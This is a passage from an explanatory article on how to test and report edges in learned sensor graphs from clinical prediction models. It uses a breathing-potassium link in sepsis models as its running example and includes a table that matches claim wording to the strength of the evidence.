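Measurements taken after the sample can reveal a shared cause that the adjustments missed. Breathing at noon can't affect a potassium sample taken at eight that morning. If the noon respiration rate is related to the morning potassium about as strongly as the respiration rate from before the sample is, the severity of the illness or another lasting cause probably explains both relationships.

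### Changing the breathing

The last step is to change one quantity and measure the other. Doctors could raise and lower the breathing rate on a ventilator within a safe range, in random order, and measure potassium after each period. If the change in potassium typically varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L, detecting an average change of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about

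7.84 × (0.3 / 0.2)² ≈ 18 patients

A clear finding of no change would end the search for a direct effect. A change would support the mechanism but not the whole claim, which is that the effect occurs in patients who breathe without a ventilator and that sepsis makes it larger.

A prospective study can separately test whether the relationship helps to predict sepsis. Liu and colleagues recommend testing their model at more institutions and then running it silently, with its predictions for current patients hidden from staff. Researchers could run two sepsis models this way, one that includes the relationship between breathing and potassium and one that doesn't. If both predict equally well, the relationship doesn't improve early warning, even if it is real.

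The potassium edge does not seem to have gone beyond the first of these steps. The papers on WaveGNN, GARLIC, MTFP-DG and CVTA discuss Raindrop only as a competing design or a benchmark, and none of them tests this edge.

### What to report beside a graph

A paper that shows a sensor graph should state which readings enter the edge formula, which way information moves along each arrow, and whether a weight can be negative. It should also report the substitution test, the number of training runs that contained each highlighted edge, and the number of edges the researchers examined before choosing which to discuss. If experts reviewed the edges, readers need to know how many random edges the same experts accepted. Publishing the full matrices from every run takes almost no effort and lets others check edges that the paper doesn't mention.

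The wording should match the evidence. In the table, A and B are two sensors.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The weight in one trained model | "The model gives the edge from A to B a large weight." |
| Changing the edge alters predictions more than changing comparable edges | "This model's predictions depend on the edge." |
| The edge returns across seeds and samples of patients | "Models of this design tend to learn the edge from these data." |
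| The difference between groups passes a corrected test in new patients | "The edge weight differs between patients with and without the label." |
| An adjusted regression finds the relationship in several hospitals | "A and B are associated after adjustment for the listed factors." |
| A controlled change in A is followed by a change in B | "Changing A changes B in these patients." |

Zhang and colleagues state that the potassium edge is important for predicting sepsis early. That claim would need the evidence in the second row, which they did not report.

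### Uses for an unconfirmed graph

A graph can be useful before anyone confirms an edge, particularly to the people who maintain the data and the model. In MIMIC-III, CVTA's attention connected "KCL" with "Potassium Chloride", two names for the same treatment. Joshi and Hauskrecht present this as a sign that the attention is meaningful. The connection also helps with maintaining the database, because someone can now merge the two entries.

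GARLIC's list contains a possible shortcut. Five of its 16 edges end at inspired oxygen, whereas an even spread over the 34 sensors would give about one edge for every two sensors. Staff often set the oxygen level, so these edges may reflect how they respond to a deteriorating patient. The developers could retrain the model without that sensor to see how much performance depends on it.

A hospital could also compare graphs from one month to the next. If all the edges from lactate suddenly weaken, the laboratory may have changed its units or added lactate to a standard panel. In each of these cases, a misleading edge does little harm, because someone can check the records the same day and no patient's treatment depends on the answer.
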